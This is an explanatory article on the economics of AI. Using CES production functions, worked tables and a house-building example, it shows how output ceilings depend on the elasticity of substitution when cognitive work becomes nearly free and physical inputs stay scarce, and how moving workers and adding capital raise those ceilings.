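# How far AI cognitive work can raise output while physical inputs stay scarce

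## Cognitive work, physical inputs and output

Artificial intelligence (AI) is lowering the price of cognitive work, meaning work that a person can do at a computer, such as writing, calculating, designing, planning and programming. Almost everything people buy also requires physical inputs, meaning machines, buildings, materials, energy and people working on site, and the supply of these grows slowly. Economists want to know how far total output can rise when cognitive work becomes almost free and physical inputs stay scarce.

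The price of AI work is falling much faster than the capital stock or the population is growing. Kording and Marinescu (2025) report in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* that the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. The stock of capital in use in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, and the population grows by less than 1 percent a year. Forecasts differ depending on which of these speeds the forecaster expects the whole economy to follow. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) cite Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has said that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that income per person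 in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for a century and a half, a period that included the arrival of electrification, engines and the internet.

### A firm that designs and erects houses

A hypothetical firm has an office that draws plans and crews that build houses. Software begins to produce as many correct plans as the firm wants, instantly and for free. Nothing else changes, including the crews, the trucks, the timber and the time concrete takes to harden. How much more does the firm produce?

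*Cost of Constructing a Home-2024* (Lynch, 2025), a survey of American builders for the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), put architecture and engineering at $6,480 of an average construction cost of $428,215, or 1.5 percent. Framing took 16.6 percent and interior finishes 24.1 percent. These figures are rough because only 41 builders gave usable answers. Builders also do cognitive work besides design. If all their overhead, marketing and sales commission counted as cognitive work, which is a generous assumption, these and design would together come to about a tenth of the sale price. The other construction costs also include some cognitive work, such as an electrician's planning of the circuits.

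Time is another constraint. According to NAHB's *Single-Family Home Construction Time Declines in 2025* (2026), the average single-family home finished in 2025 took 8.8 months from permit to completion: 1.4 months before work began and 7.4 months of building. Most of the drawing comes before the permit, so producing plans instantly would barely shorten those months. Better scheduling might. The time isn't fixed, since the same process took about 1.6 months less in 2015. NAHB suggests that stricter regulation and a shortage of skilled labour may explain the increase.

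If every house needs one plan and the crews can finish twenty houses a year, the firm still finishes twenty but saves $6,480 on each. If it spends the savings on more construction, it can build about 1.5 percent more (leaving aside the cost of land), or roughly one extra house every three years. It can build more than that only if good plans can save some labour and timber.

### Production functions and marginal product

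Economists describe such a case with a production function, a formula that gives the output obtainable from stated amounts of inputs. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Production functions* uses the example of a farmer who works a fixed plot of land. The first hour of the day yields 17 bushels of grain and the sixth only 3.3. The extra output from one more unit of an input, with everything else held constant, is called that input's marginal product. Here it falls because the amount of land stays the same as the hours increase. A tractor changes the function itself, so six hours of work yield 50.7 bushels instead of 40.6.

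In the house firm, plans correspond to the hours and crews to the land. The first plan for a site is very valuable because the firm can't build a house without it. A second, better plan may save a load of timber, while the thousandth saves only a few nails.

Falling marginal products alone do not guarantee a ceiling on output. Whether there is one depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Gains of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on never add up to more than 2, but the sum of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on grows without limit.

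An input's cost share, the fraction of total spending that goes to it before a change, measures how strongly output responds to small changes in that input. This holds because a firm that buys inputs sensibly in a competitive market keeps adding an input, such as design, until the last dollar spent on it brings in a dollar's worth of output. If design's cost share is 1.5 percent, 10 percent more design raises output by about 0.15 percent. The cost share is not enough to estimate the effect of a vast increase in design, because design's marginal product changes along the way and the share does not show how fast.

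### Complements and substitutes

We also need to know how readily one input can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If design becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to construction and a firm responds by using 0.5 percent more design per unit of construction, σ is 0.5. If it uses 2 percent more, σ is 2. Inputs are complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one. Plans and carpenters are complements, since extra drawings can't replace the work of building. On-site carpentry and factory-made wall panels are closer to substitutes.

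σ is easy to misinterpret unless the two inputs it refers to are named. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing economies, applies it to AI and the workers it might replace. Kording and Marinescu apply it to cognitive output and physical output. The two values can differ widely because AI may replace a draughtsman almost perfectly but be unable to replace a bricklayer.

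When one of two complements becomes cheaper, its share of spending falls. The firm buys more design, but not enough to make up for the lower price. Something like this has happened to computers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, note that a chip now carries 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers as a return on capital fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. They take this as evidence that σ is below one. The share had risen in the late 1990s, so the evidence is stronger for the last 25 years than for the whole computer age.

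Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, and Jones estimates that an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer. The exact figure depends on σ, but the reasoning is the same as for the house firm's plans. Output would still be limited by the things software does not do.

Jones uses the term "weak link" for a task that is essential and slow to improve, and that therefore limits total output when tasks are complements. He compares production to a chain, where making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong may achieve little because the other three still limit the chain's strength. In Jones and Tonetti's limiting case, every task but one is in infinite supply, and output equals the supply of that one. For example, a builder with unlimited plans, lumber and wiring but a single roofer can complete only as many houses as that roofer can roof.

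### Why economists count tasks

Economists break production down into tasks because parts of the same job can be automated at different times. A construction site manager, for example, writes the schedule at a desk and walks round the site to check that the walls are straight. Software can take over the scheduling long before any machine takes over the inspection, so there is no good way to classify the whole job as automated or not.

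In Jones and Tonetti's model, either labour or capital (machines and software) can perform each task, and the two are perfect substitutes within a task. The tasks themselves are complements, as when building a house requires all of them. A firm gives each task to whichever performs it more cheaply. Suppose a draughtsman costs $50 an hour and takes 40 hours to draw a plan, for a total of $2,000. The firm won't use software that produces an equally good plan for $3,000. If the software's price falls below $2,000, or wages rise enough to make the draughtsman more expensive, the task passes from labour to capital, even though the software's plan is no better.

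When the firm switches from human drafting to software, both methods cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The firm saves money afterwards, as the software's price falls to $1,000 and then $200 while the cost of an hour of human drafting stays the same. If design became free overnight, the price would skip the point where the two methods cost the same, and the firm would save money immediately.

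Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed, so tilling the soil by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor counts as one task done in three ways. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, let new tasks appear in which people have the advantage, and these raise the demand for labour again. A model without new tasks may estimate a house builder's output accurately but fail to predict what work its former draughtsmen move into.

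### Which tasks count as cognitive

Kording and Marinescu count a task as cognitive only if a person could do it remotely, and as physical if someone has to be in a particular place to do it. An older classification, from Autor and colleagues in 2003, separated cognitive tasks from manual ones and routine tasks from non-routine ones. Under Kording and Marinescu's definition, surgery, courtroom argument and classroom teaching are physical, even though they demand a great deal of thought. In the house firm, structural calculations, cost estimates, permit applications and orders for materials are cognitive, while digging, wiring and the manager's walk round the site are physical.

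The reasoning comes from robotics and neuroscience, where an "effector" is anything that acts on the physical world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence directs the effector and reduces waste. Once no waste is left, more intelligence adds nothing, which Kording and Marinescu call saturation. Their essay for general readers, *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, gives the example of a baseball player with a perfect brain, who would still miss some balls because they are out of reach or too fast for the body.

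They defend classifying teaching as physical work with evidence from the pandemic, when American school districts that taught remotely had markedly worse results. This supports the case for classrooms, but the evidence concerns the video lessons of those years, and later AI tutors may do better. Physical tasks can also become cognitive ones, as when a doctor's appointment becomes a video call.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) divides cognitive from physical inputs differently, separating the machines that perform physical actions from the instructions, human or artificial, that direct them. A surgeon's judgement would then be cognitive even though the operation is physical. The paper also counts computer hardware as physical capital, whereas Kording and Marinescu count computing power as part of AI. The choice matters because anyone modelling AI as free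 has to specify whether the data centres are free too.

### Levels and growth rates

The house firm's 1.5 percent is a gain in the level of output. If it arrives over three years, the firm grows half a percentage point faster each year and then returns to its old growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call this a level effect, meaning a one-time rise that brings no faster growth later. A growth effect changes the long-run growth rate. The software example is also a level effect. A gain of 2 percent equals about one ordinary year of American growth.

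Large level effects can look like growth effects while they last. Moll and Imas therefore advise asking first how much richer people will be in, say, 15 years, and only then working out the annual rate. Twice as rich sounds like a revolution and takes 4.7 percent a year. Ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. Compound growth gives these multiples of today's output:

| Growth per year | After 15 years | After 30 years |
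|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 10 | 100 |

At the old growth rate of 2 percent a year, output would rise 35 percent in 15 years. To double output in that time, AI would have to raise it about 50 percent above that path. Because adoption starts slowly, growth in the later years would have to be well above the 4.7 percent annual average that doubling requires.

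A 50% rise is far more than the house firm got from free design, but the firm had to keep its crews and methods almost unchanged. An economy can adjust more, because draughtsmen can retrain as roofers, savings can pay for more machinery, and the software that first drew up plans may later run the machines on site. Each of these changes the calculation, as does the value of σ. How much does abundant cognitive work raise output, and under which assumptions about everything else?

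## The ceiling when cognitive work becomes unlimited

The house firm's gain was easy to work out because design was a small part of its costs. Cognitive work is a far larger share of a whole economy's costs, so economists need a formula that includes σ. Jones and Tonetti, Kording and Marinescu, and many others in this debate use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs.

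### The CES function

With two inputs, the function is

Y = [α·C^ρ + (1 − α)·P^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, C is the amount of cognitive work and P is the amount of physical inputs. The weight α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much cognitive work counts relative to physical inputs. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other.

The function is a kind of average of the two inputs. When ρ is 1, it is the ordinary weighted average, and a firm can fully make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. As ρ falls, the average moves closer to the scarcer input.

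To get from ρ to σ, consider how a firm that keeps its costs down responds to prices. With a CES function, if cognitive work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to physical inputs, the firm uses about 1/(1 − ρ) percent more of it per unit of physical inputs. That percentage is the elasticity of substitution, so

σ = 1/(1 − ρ), or equivalently ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A ρ of −1 therefore means a σ of 0.5, a ρ of 0 means a σ of 1, and a ρ of 0.5 means a σ of 2. Complements have a σ below one and so a negative ρ, which puts a ceiling on output.

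### Multiplying one input

If we measure C, P and Y as multiples of their present levels, all three start at 1. At that point, 1 percent more cognitive work raises output by α percent. In a competitive market this response equals cognitive work's share of costs, s, so α = s. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its model by defining the weights as shares of spending in the base period. This is convenient because statisticians can measure spending but can't observe α directly.

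Now multiply cognitive work by m and leave physical inputs at 1. Output becomes this multiple of its old level:

Gain = [(1 − s) + s·m^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With a cost share of one third and a σ of 0.5, both exponents are −1 and the formula simplifies to 1/(2/3 + 1/(3m)). Doubling cognitive work gives 1/(0.667 + 0.167), or 1.20 times the old output. Ten times as much cognitive work gives 1.43 times the old output, and a hundred times as much gives 1.49.

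The same arithmetic applies to a three-hour trip with one hour by train and two on foot. A train that is 100 times faster cuts the trip to 2 hours and 36 seconds, which makes the traveller 1.49 times as fast. Even if the train took no time, two hours of walking would remain, so the traveller can never be more than 1.5 times as fast. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up of a program when only part of it runs faster.

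The general ceiling comes from letting m grow without limit. When σ is below one, the exponent on m is negative, so the term containing m shrinks towards zero and leaves

Ceiling = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti derive this result by dividing all tasks into two groups, one that machines perform with infinite productivity and one that stays unchanged. Earlier papers stated similar limits in terms of the fraction of tasks automated, which is hard to observe. Jones and Tonetti's version requires only the cost share and σ.

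Kording and Marinescu describe this saturation. Smarter controllers in a car plant, for example, can raise throughput and reduce scrap, but only up to mechanical and safety limits.

Most of the gain comes early. Kording and Marinescu simulate an economy in which the stock of AI capital doubles every six months. If cognitive work itself grew at that pace in the example above, output would rise by 20 percent in the first six months, 11 percent in the next six and only 1.5 percent in the fifth six-month period. Output would grow by 33 percent in the first year, but the faster growth would be temporary. In less than three and a half years, the economy would have 100 times as much cognitive work, and output would be within half a percent of its ceiling.

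### How the ceiling depends on σ

The table keeps the cost share at one third and shows output as a multiple of its old level.

| σ | Twice the cognitive work | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.24 | 1.80 | 2.48 | 3.38 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 2.15 | 4.64 | No ceiling |
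| 2 | 1.30 | 2.96 | 16 | No ceiling |

When σ is near zero, production needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, just as the house firm needs one plan per house, and output does not rise at all. The firm gained its 1.5 percent only by spending its savings on more construction. That can't happen in the formula, which holds physical inputs at their old level.

When σ is exactly 1, the exponents involve division by zero, so we take the limit as σ approaches 1. The gain approaches m^s, which here is the cube root of m. Economists call this the Cobb–Douglas case. Output has no ceiling, but it rises slowly. A million times as much cognitive work yields 100 times the output, and each doubling of output requires an eightfold increase in cognitive work.

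With a σ of 2, the gain is (2/3 + √m/3)², which comes to 4², or 16, when m is 100. A σ above one also has an odd implication. If physical inputs fell to zero, the formula would still give (1/3)², or a ninth of today's output. That makes no sense for houses or food, although cognitive work can fully replace some particular physical inputs, as when a video call replaces a flight. Kording and Marinescu suggest that AI experts could justify their expectation of transformative growth by treating cognitive and physical output as substitutes. (Automating the physical tasks as well is another route to such growth.)

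As σ rises towards one, it also takes a larger increase in cognitive work to get close to the ceiling. Doubling cognitive work brings three quarters of the maximum gain when σ is 0.3, while even a hundredfold increase brings only about 60 percent of it when σ is 0.75. An economy might therefore take much longer to approach the ceiling of 3.38 than the ceiling of 1.19, which makes the higher ceiling a less useful guide to the next decade.

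### Unlimited software and unlimited cognitive work

Jones and Tonetti apply the ceiling to two cases. In the first, machines become infinitely productive at all the tasks that software does now, and software accounts for 2 percent of GDP. In the second, machines become infinitely productive at all cognitive tasks. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti assume for illustration that half of this pays for cognitive tasks, which gives a share of one third.

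| Unlimited input | Cost share | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | +0.7% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive work | 33% | +14% | +19% | +50% | +238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, they report an 18 percent gain from unlimited cognitive work, though their formula gives 19 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post about Jones's published article, gives the gain as 19 percent but describes the automated part as half of all economic inputs. A share of one half would give 35 percent, so the 19 percent must refer to a share of one third.

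A rise of 19 percent equals about nine years of ordinary American growth. Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog and manages the journal that published the article, expects changes of this size to take a few decades. Spread over twenty years, a 19 percent rise would add slightly less than 0.9 percentage points to annual growth. A rise of 238 percent would equal about sixty years of ordinary growth. Whether σ is 0.3 or 0.75 therefore affects the result more than almost anything else in the calculation, even though both values describe complements.

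When the cost share is small, the percentage gain is roughly the share multiplied by σ/(1 − σ). At a σ of 0.5 that multiplier is 1, which gives Jones's rule that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by the task's share of GDP. At a σ of 0.75 the multiplier is 3. The approximation fails for large shares. For cognitive work at a σ of 0.5, it gives a gain of 33 percent, while the full formula gives 50 percent.

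The ceiling depends on the share of spending that goes to inputs that remain scarce, so it rises steeply when cognitive work's share is large. At a σ of 0.5, unlimited cognitive work would double output if it accounted for half of all spending, and raise output tenfold if it accounted for 90 percent. At a σ of 0.3, output would reach only 1.35 and 2.7 times its original level in those two cases.

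### Why the cost share shrinks

When output has a ceiling, the share of spending that goes to cognitive work falls toward zero as cognitive work becomes abundant. In the earlier example, with a cost share of one third and a σ of 0.5, firms spend one dollar on cognitive work for every two on physical inputs. At this σ, the quantity of cognitive work used with the same physical inputs rises only with the square root of the fall in its relative price, so that price must fall by a factor of 10,000 before firms will use 100 times as much. Because they then buy 100 times the quantity at a ten-thousandth of the relative price, the ratio of spending on cognitive work to spending on physical inputs falls from 1:2 to 1:200. The cost share of cognitive work falls from 33 percent to 0.5 percent.

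A small increase in cognitive work raises output in proportion to cognitive work's share of costs, so the gains shrink toward zero as that share falls. At the start, 1 percent more cognitive work raises output by a third of a percent. Once the economy has 100 times as much cognitive work, another 1 percent raises output by only 0.005 percent. Jones and Tonetti found a decline in the share of income going to computers, which fits this pattern.

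With a σ of 1, cognitive work's share of income stays at one third, so every doubling of cognitive work raises output by the same 26 percent. With a σ of 2, the share grows with the amount of cognitive work and reaches 83 percent when there is 100 times as much. The share paid to physical inputs moves the opposite way. In the case with a ceiling, nearly all income eventually goes to the people who supply physical labour or own machines, land and materials.

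The economy can still depend on cognitive work when that work makes up a tiny share of costs. At a σ of 0.5, doubling cognitive work from today's level raises output by 20 percent, but halving it lowers output by 25 percent, and cutting it to a tenth leaves a quarter of today's output.

### Small improvements and Hulten's theorem

For small changes, σ hardly matters. If cognitive work with a cost share of one third increases by 10 percent, output rises by 3.0 percent at a σ of 0.3 and by 3.3 percent at a σ of 2. Both results are close to what Hulten's theorem predicts, which is that in a competitive economy, a small improvement in one activity raises total output by the improvement times that activity's share of spending.

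If AI's effect is small, economists can use Hulten's theorem to forecast it without settling the argument over σ. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a version of the theorem to estimate how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. A rise in TFP is output growth that increases in measured capital and labour do not explain. From the share of tasks that AI will affect and the average cost saving in those tasks, he estimated a rise of about 0.7 percent, or only 0.07 percentage points a year.

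Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got a gain nearly ten times as large. They split the calculation into four factors, which are multiplied together:

| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Part of those tasks in which using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labour costs in those tasks | 27% | 40% |
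| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The estimates differ most in exposure. Acemoglu takes his figure from a study of which tasks language models could speed up considerably. Aghion and Bunel take theirs from a study of the abilities jobs require, and they treat its share of tasks as if it were a share of GDP.

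The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, which found that American firms would profit from automating only that share of vision tasks at current costs. Keeping that figure for ten years means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume that costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the figure to about 50 percent. If costs halved every year, it would be about 80 percent.

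Acemoglu estimated the saving on labour by averaging the results of two experiments, one with customer service staff and one with professionals doing writing tasks. Aghion and Bunel added a third, in which programmers improved by 55.8 percent. Acemoglu had left it out because the programming task was too narrowly defined.

On the second factor, Aghion and Bunel have the better argument. Kording and Marinescu report that AI prices halve every six months, which is faster than the fastest scenario in the vision study. Using 80 percent instead of 50 would raise Aghion and Bunel's estimate to about 1.1 percentage points a year. The savings figures are also old, since all three experiments tested tools from 2023 or earlier. Exposure is harder to judge, because a job may require an ability that AI has and still consist largely of on-site work.

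Aghion and Bunel's own range runs from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. They also tried a separate method, assuming that AI would speed up productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s or computers did in the United States around 2000. This gave 1.3 and 0.8 points. Three OECD economists, Filippucci, Gal and Schief, started from Acemoglu's method and arrived at 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to the abstract quoted by the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025), in *奇跡か伝説か?*

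Acemoglu's estimate is low because it assumes that AI will take over little work within ten years and do that work only somewhat more cheaply. Weak links have little effect on it. Multiplying the first, second and fourth factors shows that the labour AI would take over accounts for 2.6 percent of GDP. Even if AI did that work in unlimited quantities, the ceiling formula would give a gain of only 2.7 percent at a σ of 0.5. With Aghion and Bunel's numbers, the labour share is 17 percent and the ceiling is 21 percent. Someone who thinks AI will soon do most cognitive work therefore disagrees with Acemoglu about how much work AI will take over, but may still agree with him about how the economy works.

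Hulten's theorem doesn't work for very large increases in cognitive work. If cognitive work has a one-third cost share and increases a hundredfold, the theorem gives output 34 times as large, while the CES formula gives 1.49 times at a σ of 0.5. When inputs are complements, the theorem overstates the gain from a large increase because it holds the cost share fixed, although the share shrinks as cognitive work grows.

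### What the ceiling holds fixed

The ceiling formula compares two levels of output and does not estimate how long it takes to move from one to the other. It assumes that firms have finished adopting AI. It also assumes that unlimited cognitive work requires no chips, buildings or electricity. In practice, data centres compete with the rest of the economy for these inputs, so this assumption makes the ceiling too high.

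Other assumptions make the ceiling too low. One is that the quantity of machines, buildings, materials and energy stays fixed, even though a richer economy could save and build more. Another is that physical tasks stay the same, with no robots taking them over and no inventions that let a crew build a house in half the time. The formula allows for cognitive work that saves materials or labour within existing methods, since that is part of what σ measures.

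σ itself also stays constant, and this is a considerable leap. Economists estimate it from modest changes in prices and quantities and then apply it to an economy with a hundred or a million times as much cognitive work, which nobody has ever observed. Kording and Marinescu point out that technology may gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would in effect raise σ over time. It could also fall, if firms make the easy substitutions first and then run out of them.

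The least realistic assumption is that workers who used to do cognitive tasks add nothing to the physical ones. Jones and Tonetti calculate the gain "assuming no other changes", so in their example the labour of workers who earn half of all pay drops out of production. Korinek and colleagues instead let displaced workers look for other jobs and let the capital stock grow. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. The fixed-input ceiling does not apply to that economy, because former office workers can add to the scarce input by taking jobs on building sites and in hospitals.

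## How moving workers and adding capital raise the ceiling

If free design puts a draughtsman out of work, the draughtsman can join a building crew. The size of the crews had limited the number of houses, so more houses go up. The fixed-input formula leaves out this movement of workers.

### When displaced workers move

In an economy where labour is the only input, everyone earns the same wage and anyone can do any job equally well, the cost share of cognitive work, s, equals the fraction of people who do it. Once AI supplies unlimited cognitive work, those people move to physical tasks, and the physical workforce grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). If s is one third, the physical workforce becomes 1.5 times as large.

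When cognitive work is unlimited, output is proportional to physical inputs. The larger workforce therefore multiplies the fixed-input ceiling by the same factor:

Ceiling with movement = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti derive a term of the same form for labour productivity, with s replaced by the fraction of tasks that machines perform. They explain that the same number of workers concentrate on fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labour.

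With a cost share of one third, the two ceilings compare as follows.

| σ | Workers stay idle | Workers move |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 3.38 | 5.06 |

At a σ of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, moving displaced workers into physical jobs raises the maximum gain in output from 19 percent to 78 percent. Raising σ to 0.5 while those workers stay idle has a smaller effect, lifting the maximum gain to 50 percent. The 78 percent figure assumes that people who change jobs, such as accountants who become electricians, are as productive as those already there. If they are only half as productive, the physical workforce in effect grows by a quarter instead of a half, and the maximum gain at a σ of 0.3 is 49 percent.

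### Amdahl's law

When σ is near zero, the ceiling when workers can move is 1/(1 − s). Suppose a unit of housing takes one hour of cognitive work and two hours of physical work. If the cognitive work is no longer needed and that hour of labour moves to physical work, the same three hours produce one and a half units.

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967. The fixed-input formula at a σ of 0.5 happens to have the same algebraic form, but an economy where workers can move also works like a computer. A processor that finishes one part of a program early goes on to the next, just as the draughtsman goes on to roofing.

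*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a model of how much human effort AI-assisted work still requires, pairs Amdahl's law with John Gustafson's 1988 counterpoint that people with faster computers often run larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. The economic equivalent would be customers responding to free design by buying products that contain more design, such as video games instead of furniture. A σ above zero allows for some of this shift, which is why the lower rows of the table show larger gains.

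### Adding capital

Former office workers need tools, vehicles and buildings to do physical work. The following example uses invented round numbers, not estimates of the real economy. At the start, cognitive labour, physical labour and capital each receive a third of income, and all the capital is used in physical production. All workers earn the same wage. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between cognitive and physical output is 0.5. Physical output is Cobb–Douglas with equal shares for labour and capital, so it is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and capital.

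First, cognitive work becomes unlimited. Physical inputs account for two thirds of costs, so output rises to 1/(2/3), or 1.5 times its old level.

Next, the cognitive workers take physical jobs, which doubles the physical workforce. With the same amount of capital, physical output rises by the square root of 2, about 1.41, and total output reaches 2.12 times its old level. That is a little less than the 2.25 in the labour-only economy because twice as many workers now share the same machines.

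Finally, capital grows until its ratio to output returns to its starting value. If output and capital both grow to Y times their starting levels, then Y = 2.12 × √Y, so Y is 2.12 squared, or about 4.5.

| | Output | Wage in physical jobs | Return on a unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlimited cognitive work | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Workers move | 2.12 | 1.59 | 3.18 |
| Capital grows in step with output | 4.5 | 3.38 | 1.5 |

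The last column shows why people would build more capital. After the workers move, each machine earns more than three times its old return because so many people want to use it. When output has reached 4.5 times its old level, the return is still 50% higher than at the start. If investors kept building until the return fell to its original level, output would reach 6.75 times its old level.

Adding capital is slow. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 percent of its output and that 5 percent of capital wears out each year. With those figures and underlying growth of 3 percent a year, output in the example economy would be 2.9 times its level without AI after ten years and 3.4 times after twenty, even if all the workers moved on the first day.

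Land, including sites near city centres, and some mineral deposits lower the final figure because nobody can build more of them. If a fifth of the income attributed to capital in the illustration actually went to land, output would level off at 3.5 times its old level instead of 4.5. The final figure would also be lower, at about 3.4, if former cognitive workers were half as productive in physical jobs.

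New capital may also go into AI rather than into physical equipment such as cranes. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models an economy in which physical capital and AI capital compete for savings. An improvement in AI raises the return on both, but it raises the return on AI capital more, so investment shifts away from physical capital. In such an economy, building data centres could delay the investment that would make displaced workers productive.

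### Why wages can rise and then fall

In the illustration, wages in physical jobs rise when cognitive work becomes unlimited and fall back when the office workers move into them. Kording and Marinescu study the same two forces as AI gradually takes over cognitive tasks. In their model, a physical sector combines workers with physical capital, and a cognitive sector (which they call the intelligence sector) combines workers with AI capital. A CES function then combines the two sectors' output. Workers move freely between the sectors until both pay the same wage.

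The two levels allow AI to replace workers easily within cognitive work even though cognitive work as a whole does not easily replace physical work. With total labour set to 1, the baseline values are:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| σ between physical and cognitive output | 0.6 | Capital and labour in US manufacturing |
| σ between physical capital and labour | 0.6 | The same estimates |
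| σ among cognitive tasks | 2.2 | Estimates for similar traded goods |
| Returns to scale in cognitive work | 0.94 | Professional services firms |
| Physical capital | 1.38 | 4.6 units per worker for 30% of workers |
| AI capital | 9 | Chosen to make AI abundant |
| Weight of capital in the physical sector | 0.70 | Chosen to make wages rise and then fall |
| Weight of physical output in total output | 0.20 | Chosen to make wages rise and then fall |

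With returns to scale of 0.94, doubling all the inputs to cognitive work slightly less than doubles the sector's output. The 30 percent figure comes from a survey of job requirements, which found that 29.6 percent of American workers need to use their feet or legs at work.

Kording and Marinescu first hold both kinds of capital fixed and raise the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI performs from zero to one. Because the first two values of σ in the table are equal, the wage depends only on output per physical worker. A 1 percent rise in that ratio raises the wage by about 1.7 percent. Automation increases output, which raises the ratio, but it also moves workers into the physical sector, which lowers it.

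Their paper shows the results as graphs. Solving their equations at the baseline values gives these figures, with output and the wage as multiples of their levels before any automation:

| Cognitive tasks AI performs | Workers in physical jobs | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 1 | 1 |
| 14% | 48% | 3.1 | 1.31 |
| 35% | 63% | 4.1 | 1.33 |
| 90% | 93% | 5.6 | 1.16 |
| All | 100% | 5.8 | 1.07 |

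At first, abundant AI raises output so much that physical workers' wages rise even as others join them. Later, automating another task adds less output, while more workers share the same 1.38 units of physical capital. The wage then gradually falls from its peak, though in this baseline it ends slightly above where it began.

Kording and Marinescu's rough guess is that computers had already automated about 14 percent of cognitive tasks by 2018. At that point in the baseline economy (second row), the wage is within 2 percent of its peak, so almost all of the rise would be over. But this is weak evidence about actual wages, because the last two weights were chosen to make wages rise and then fall. If physical output has a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.20, wages rise all the way to full automation.

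A higher elasticity of substitution between the sectors (σ) raises output more but lowers late-stage wages. After full automation, the wage is far below its starting level when σ is 0.9 and above it when σ is 0.5. Workers who have moved to physical jobs earn more when customers can't easily replace what they produce with something digital.

More physical capital helps these workers. When Kording and Marinescu double it in their model, wages rise faster and reach a higher peak. They suggest subsidising investment in sectors such as construction and hospitality, and consider slowing automation to allow time for that investment. In the model, wages can fall only if automation is moving workers out of cognitive jobs. A falling share of cognitive employment would therefore be an early warning, while a stable share would suggest that automation is not yet pushing average wages down.

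### When AI capital keeps growing

In a second set of simulations, AI takes over all cognitive tasks within five years and the stock of AI capital keeps doubling, while physical capital stays fixed.

If AI capital doubles every six months, it grows about a thousandfold in those five years. Wages rise quickly throughout and level off after full automation. If it doubles every 24 months, it grows less than sixfold. Wages rise more slowly, but they don't fall as they did in the earlier simulation, because each physical worker benefits from the growing supply of cognitive work.

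Kording and Marinescu find that wages fall only when they combine the slower doubling with a σ of 1.33 between the sectors, which makes the sectors substitutes. Wages then drop before full automation and grow without limit afterwards. So an AI expert who expects endless growth from cheap cognitive work may also have to expect wages to fall first.

Output can level off at a high level. At the baseline values, the limit as AI capital becomes infinite is about 18 times the output of the economy with no automation, or about 6 times that of the economy with 14 percent automation. Physical production starts with only a quarter of income in this baseline, so the cognitive share is much higher than the one third in Jones and Tonetti's example. Kording and Marinescu correctly describe their result as a bounded transformation, but someone who expects AI to make the economy several times richer could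 accept their model with its baseline parameters.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues' September 2026 model of the American economy includes three things that the calculations above leave out: how much work AI will do by a particular date, how many displaced workers will have found jobs by then, and how much capital investors will have added.

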